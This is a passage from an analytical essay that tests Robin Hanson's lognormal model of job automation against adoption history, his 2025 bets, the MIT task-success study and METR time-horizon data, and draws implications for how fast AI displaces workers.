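A steady displacement rate can therefore come from slow adoption as well as from widely spread thresholds. Suppose that employers automate each job some years after computers become able to do it, and that this delay varies between jobs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of *L* years, unrelated to the job's threshold. Without any delay, the dates at which jobs become automated have a standard deviation of *s*/*g* years, where *s* is the spread of thresholds in doublings and *g* the number of doublings a year. With the delay, it becomes

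√((*s*/*g*)² + *L*²)

If computing power doubles every two years, a spread of 10 doublings with no variation in delay gives displacement dates a standard deviation of 20 years. A spread of one doubling, the case that produced a tsunami earlier, gives 20.1 years if delays have a standard deviation of 20 years. The two curves are almost identical, so nobody could distinguish these cases using only a record of past displacement.

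They differ in what happens when computing power grows faster. If it doubles every year instead, it passes the widely spread thresholds twice as fast, and the 20 years shrink to 10. With long delays, the period is still 20 years. So slow adoption supports Hanson's forecast of gradual change even if most jobs have similar thresholds, but only while the delays last.

Many past inventions took that long to spread. Deming and colleagues recount that inventors built steam-powered threshing machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began using steam engines to thresh grain only in the 1860s, and mechanization was not complete until tractors spread in the twentieth century. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and twenty years later only 3% of US homes had electric lighting. Only half of factory capacity was electrified by the early 1920s.

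The farm data are also evidence against explaining a steady rate by computing thresholds alone, because farm work had been declining along a nearly straight line for about sixty years before electronic computers existed. Hanson's broader version of the argument, which uses thresholds of machine ability of any kind, could cover tractors, but only if farm machinery also improved exponentially. The historical record is consistent with the lognormal assumption but does not confirm it.

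### The two bets that fell due in 2025

Hanson also bet money that there would be no automation boom by 2025. *AI Boom Bet Offers* (Hanson 2014) gives the terms of the two bets he later mentioned in the Reason review.

The first bet was on labour's share of US income, as measured by BLS. Hanson bet the blogger Chris Hallquist $1,200 against $100 that it would not fall below 40% by 2025. The share had dropped from 64% to 58% over the previous decade. Hanson did not think this was mainly due to automation, and he expected that the share might keep falling. He declared victory on 1 January 2025 and said Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". Even if the bet ran to the end of that year, he won comfortably. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, as first published in March. That was the lowest since the series began in 1947, and BLS reported a new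 low of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026.

The outcome rules out a collapse in labour's share by 2025, but it is weak evidence about the spread of thresholds. At 12–1 odds, Hallquist's side was worth taking for anyone who gave a collapse more than a one-in-13 chance, including someone who put the chance at 10% and so expected to lose. *Lognormal Jobs* also makes no prediction about labour's share, because the model leaves out wages. Machines can take over many jobs while the share stays high, if displaced workers find other work that pays well.

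The second bet was that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of US GDP by 2025. Hanson offered 20–1 odds, and a Twitter user took the other side for $50. Hanson argued that if new software could suddenly do many more jobs, businesses would buy much more hardware to run it. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis data he cited, hardware's share of GDP had fallen from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012.

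Hanson won this one easily too. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for computer and electronic product manufacturing, which appears to be the one he used, shows about $300 billion for 2024, its latest year. US GDP was already $18.3 trillion in 2015, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), and about $29 trillion in 2024, so the industry's share was roughly 1%. It would have had to grow about fivefold in a single year to reach the 5% at which Hanson would lose.

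But the figure measures what manufacturers in the United States add to the value of their products, so it leaves out imported chips and servers. A boom in hardware purchases could therefore barely change it. Deming and colleagues use private investment in software and information-processing equipment, which is closer to a measure of purchases. This investment had risen back above 4% of GDP by 2023, near its 2000 peak of almost 4.5%, and they attribute much of the increase to the computing power needed to train AI models. Their measure includes software, so Hanson's 5% threshold doesn't apply to it.

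Hardware spending is a poor guide to how many thresholds computers have crossed. Between 1997 and 2012, hardware's share of GDP fell by about a third, while computing power grew about 180-fold, assuming it doubled every two years.

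## What current AI systems and job data show

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 6,648 tasks from O*NET that people are paid to do, and asked experienced workers whether the results were good enough. This is a more direct test than hardware spending and comes closer than anything else to measuring what Hanson assumed, though it covers only work that a language model can do in text.

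### Waves and tides

Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech contrast two ways automation might arrive. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. This would happen if many thresholds were close together. In a "rising tide", models improve gradually on all kinds of tasks.

The researchers used GPT-4 to identify O*NET tasks on which a language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They collected about 12,000 examples of these tasks and had five of 41 models attempt each example. People with experience of the work gave the outputs more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the output without edits.

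The success-duration curve shows how the share of acceptable outputs changes with *T*, the time the task takes a human:

P(success) = Λ(*α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) into a probability. The slope *β* is shallow, at −0.27. From the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers the rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. For the best models of mid-2024, the fitted success rate falls from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days.

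Those models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%, and success rates were rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across a wide range of task lengths. Mertens and colleagues project that if the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, or 78% to 91% if the output must be better than an average worker's.

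They also report that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but they warn against relying on this number. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in those rates greatly increases the task length at which a model succeeds 60% of the time. The doubling time can therefore be short even when there is very little extra automation.

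### The tide in Hanson's terms

In the MIT trend, the log-odds of success rise by about 0.4 a year. At that pace, the success rate on a typical task rises from 25% to 75% in five and a half years. In the first worked example of Hanson's model, with a spread of 10 doublings and computing power doubling every two years, the share of jobs automated takes 27 years to rise from 25% to 75%. Progress can therefore follow a gradual curve and still cover most of the sampled tasks within a few years.

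This speed is compatible with a wide spread of thresholds. If each success rate is treated as the share of tasks for which models have passed the threshold, the dates of passing have a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. Korinek estimated in 2024 that effective compute for frontier training was growing about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. Multiplying 4.5 years by that rate gives a spread of about 15 doublings, wider than in the 27-year example. Models pass the thresholds quickly despite this spread because effective compute is growing much faster than Moore's law.

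That reading may be wrong, however, because models could average 60% without reliably succeeding at some tasks and failing at the rest, as Hanson's thresholds imply. They might instead have about a 60% chance of success on nearly every task, in which case their performance is similar across tasks and will improve on all of them together.

The differences between groups of tasks are small enough that the second possibility is worth taking seriously. Among O*NET's job families, average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. At 0.4 a year, legal tasks are about two years behind installation, maintenance and repair tasks, and five-day tasks are about two and a half years behind six-minute ones.

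This matters if employers hand over a task only once a model is reliable enough. If they require 90% success, the six-minute tasks would reach that level in early 2028 on the MIT trend, and the five-day tasks in mid-2030. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake workers on large groups of tasks from one year to the next. That follows for average success rates, but even if those rates rise evenly, many tasks can still reach an employer's standard within two or three years.

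The selection of tasks also makes the spread look narrower than it is across the economy. The sample leaves out purely physical work, and the screening removed tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones a language model could barely help with. Each task had to fit in a single prompt with all the necessary information, which excludes work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. The tasks left out probably include many of those with the highest thresholds.

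Another result complicates Hanson's use of computing power as the scale. Larger models beat smaller ones by much more on short tasks than on long ones, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. Bigger models and newer models therefore bring different tasks within reach, whereas Hanson's model ranks all jobs in one fixed order on a single scale.

### Steeper curves on software tasks

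METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task these systems can complete, mostly in software and research. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

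When Mertens and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's earlier data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep as in their own data. With that slope, making a task ten times longer cuts success from 60% to about 34%. Dropping very short tasks, to check whether they explained the difference, left the slope at −0.99. Errors in estimating task length could flatten their own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think it more likely comes from the kind of work, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers and most office work does not.

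Even METR's steeper curve implies a fairly slow wave. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. With a slope of −1.08, success on a given task would then rise from 10% to 90% in about four years, compared with eleven on the MIT trend. The wave would be faster if individual models have steeper curves than the data as a whole.

Neither curve shows how power thresholds are distributed, because the time a task takes a person is not a measure of the computing power it needs. Long division takes a person far longer than recognising a face but needs much less computing power. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time translates into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and it rises fairly steadily outside that range.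 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In Hanson's terms, the 2-to-30-minute tasks are a small clump.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

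*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, covers longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

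Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

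Length may therefore be the wrong way to sort tasks. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a problem if a program can check the answers, but they can't do this for choosing a research direction. If task length matters less than whether the answer can be checked, the economy may look like the mixture Hanson conceded to his commenter, in which one group of tasks is steadily automated while another remains hard to automate.

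### What faster progress does to the rate

In Hanson's model, the rate of job displacement is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If that growth rate suddenly rises, displacement immediately speeds up by the same factor, even if no large group of jobs needs about the same amount of computing power to automate.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

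The table applies this factor and a smaller one to the first worked example. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving on the company's own index of benchmark scores.

| Growth in computing power | Peak displacement rate, per year | Time from a quarter of jobs automated to three quarters |
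|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 2.0% | 27 years |
| 1.9 times as fast | 3.8% | 14 years |
| 7.1 times as fast | 14% | 3.8 years |

The last row illustrates what the model implies and is not a forecast, since loss and computing power are different scales. The loss may also exaggerate the acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, notes that two broader indexes of capability show no such break. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. This stage can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

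gw (2026) also offers a mundane explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated progress all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, but doubts it. If gw is right, the sevenfold rate reflects catching up and will not last.

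The 1.9-fold estimate is a more cautious guide, though it comes from a single developer and METR is unsure of the cause. It is newer than the MIT data, which end in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing could slow. If progress on their tasks has instead sped up 1.9-fold, raising the success rate from 25% to 75% would take under three years.

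A one-off increase in the growth rate makes Hanson's line steeper but keeps it straight. If the growth rate keeps rising, for instance because AI speeds up AI research, the line bends upward. If thresholds are evenly spread and the growth rate doubles every five years, the share of original jobs lost each year also doubles every five years, which is the exponential impact Hanson was arguing against. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration at Anthropic, but has no decisive evidence.

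### From capability to displacement

In *Lognormal Jobs*, a computer displaces workers as soon as it can do their job. The MIT study measures only whether AI can do the work. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed, while a real employer may have to gather it from several systems, pay for the integration and satisfy regulators. The researchers expect many jobs to change rather than disappear, with AI taking over some tasks and people keeping the rest.

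A model that does well on separate tasks can also still fail at the whole job. If a job consists of ten tasks and a model has an independent 70% chance of completing each one acceptably, it completes all ten only 3% of the time. That rises to 35% at 90% per task, and to 74% at 97%. So if task scores rise slowly, there can be a long period when almost no job can run unattended, followed by a much faster increase in the number that can.

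Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and do not treat today's institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know how to make testing faster too. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, puts AI in the same class as electricity, which factories took decades to adopt.

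The earlier formula for adoption delays shows how much differences between employers could slow displacement. Under the MIT trend, the dates at which AI becomes able to do these tasks have a standard deviation of 4.5 years. If employers' adoption delays have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standard deviation of displacement dates is 20.5 years, and at most about 2% of the tasks pass from workers to AI each year. If the standard deviation of the delays is only 5 years, the peak is about 6% a year.

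Broad employment trends are not yet enough to tell these cases apart. Labour's share of US income was already falling, and office work was already shrinking faster, before language models were widely used. A clearer sign of AI displacement would be a break in trend that is largest in the occupations where models perform best and employers have adopted them most.

### Two to four centuries

Hanson based his AI forecast on an informal survey of AI researchers, who typically said that 20 years of work had brought AI 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At a constant pace, reaching that level would take two to four centuries in total.

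The surveyed rate of progress now looks far too slow. At that rate, a gain of ten percentage points would take 20 to 40 years, but the best models gained that much on the MIT study's 1.5-hour tasks in about 15 months. The two measures differ, since the study tracks whether models do tasks acceptably and the survey tracks progress toward human ability. Models also still lag behind people in judgment. But their ability to do week-long software tasks is hard to reconcile with a forecast that puts human-level ability centuries away.

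The forecast has the same weakness as the model: it assumes a constant growth rate. At the 3.3 doublings a year that Korinek estimated for effective compute, the forecast of two to four centuries would fall to between 30 and 60 years. This calculation assumes that the researchers were right about the past, that computing power had been doubling every two years, and that each doubling brings the same amount of progress.

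Hanson has also proposed insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. Payment would depend on job losses, so AI could pass most tests of ability years before anyone collected. Gradual automation would also delay payment to people who lost their jobs early. In the 27-year example, someone who lost a job when computers had taken 16% of all jobs would wait another 20 years for the total to reach half.
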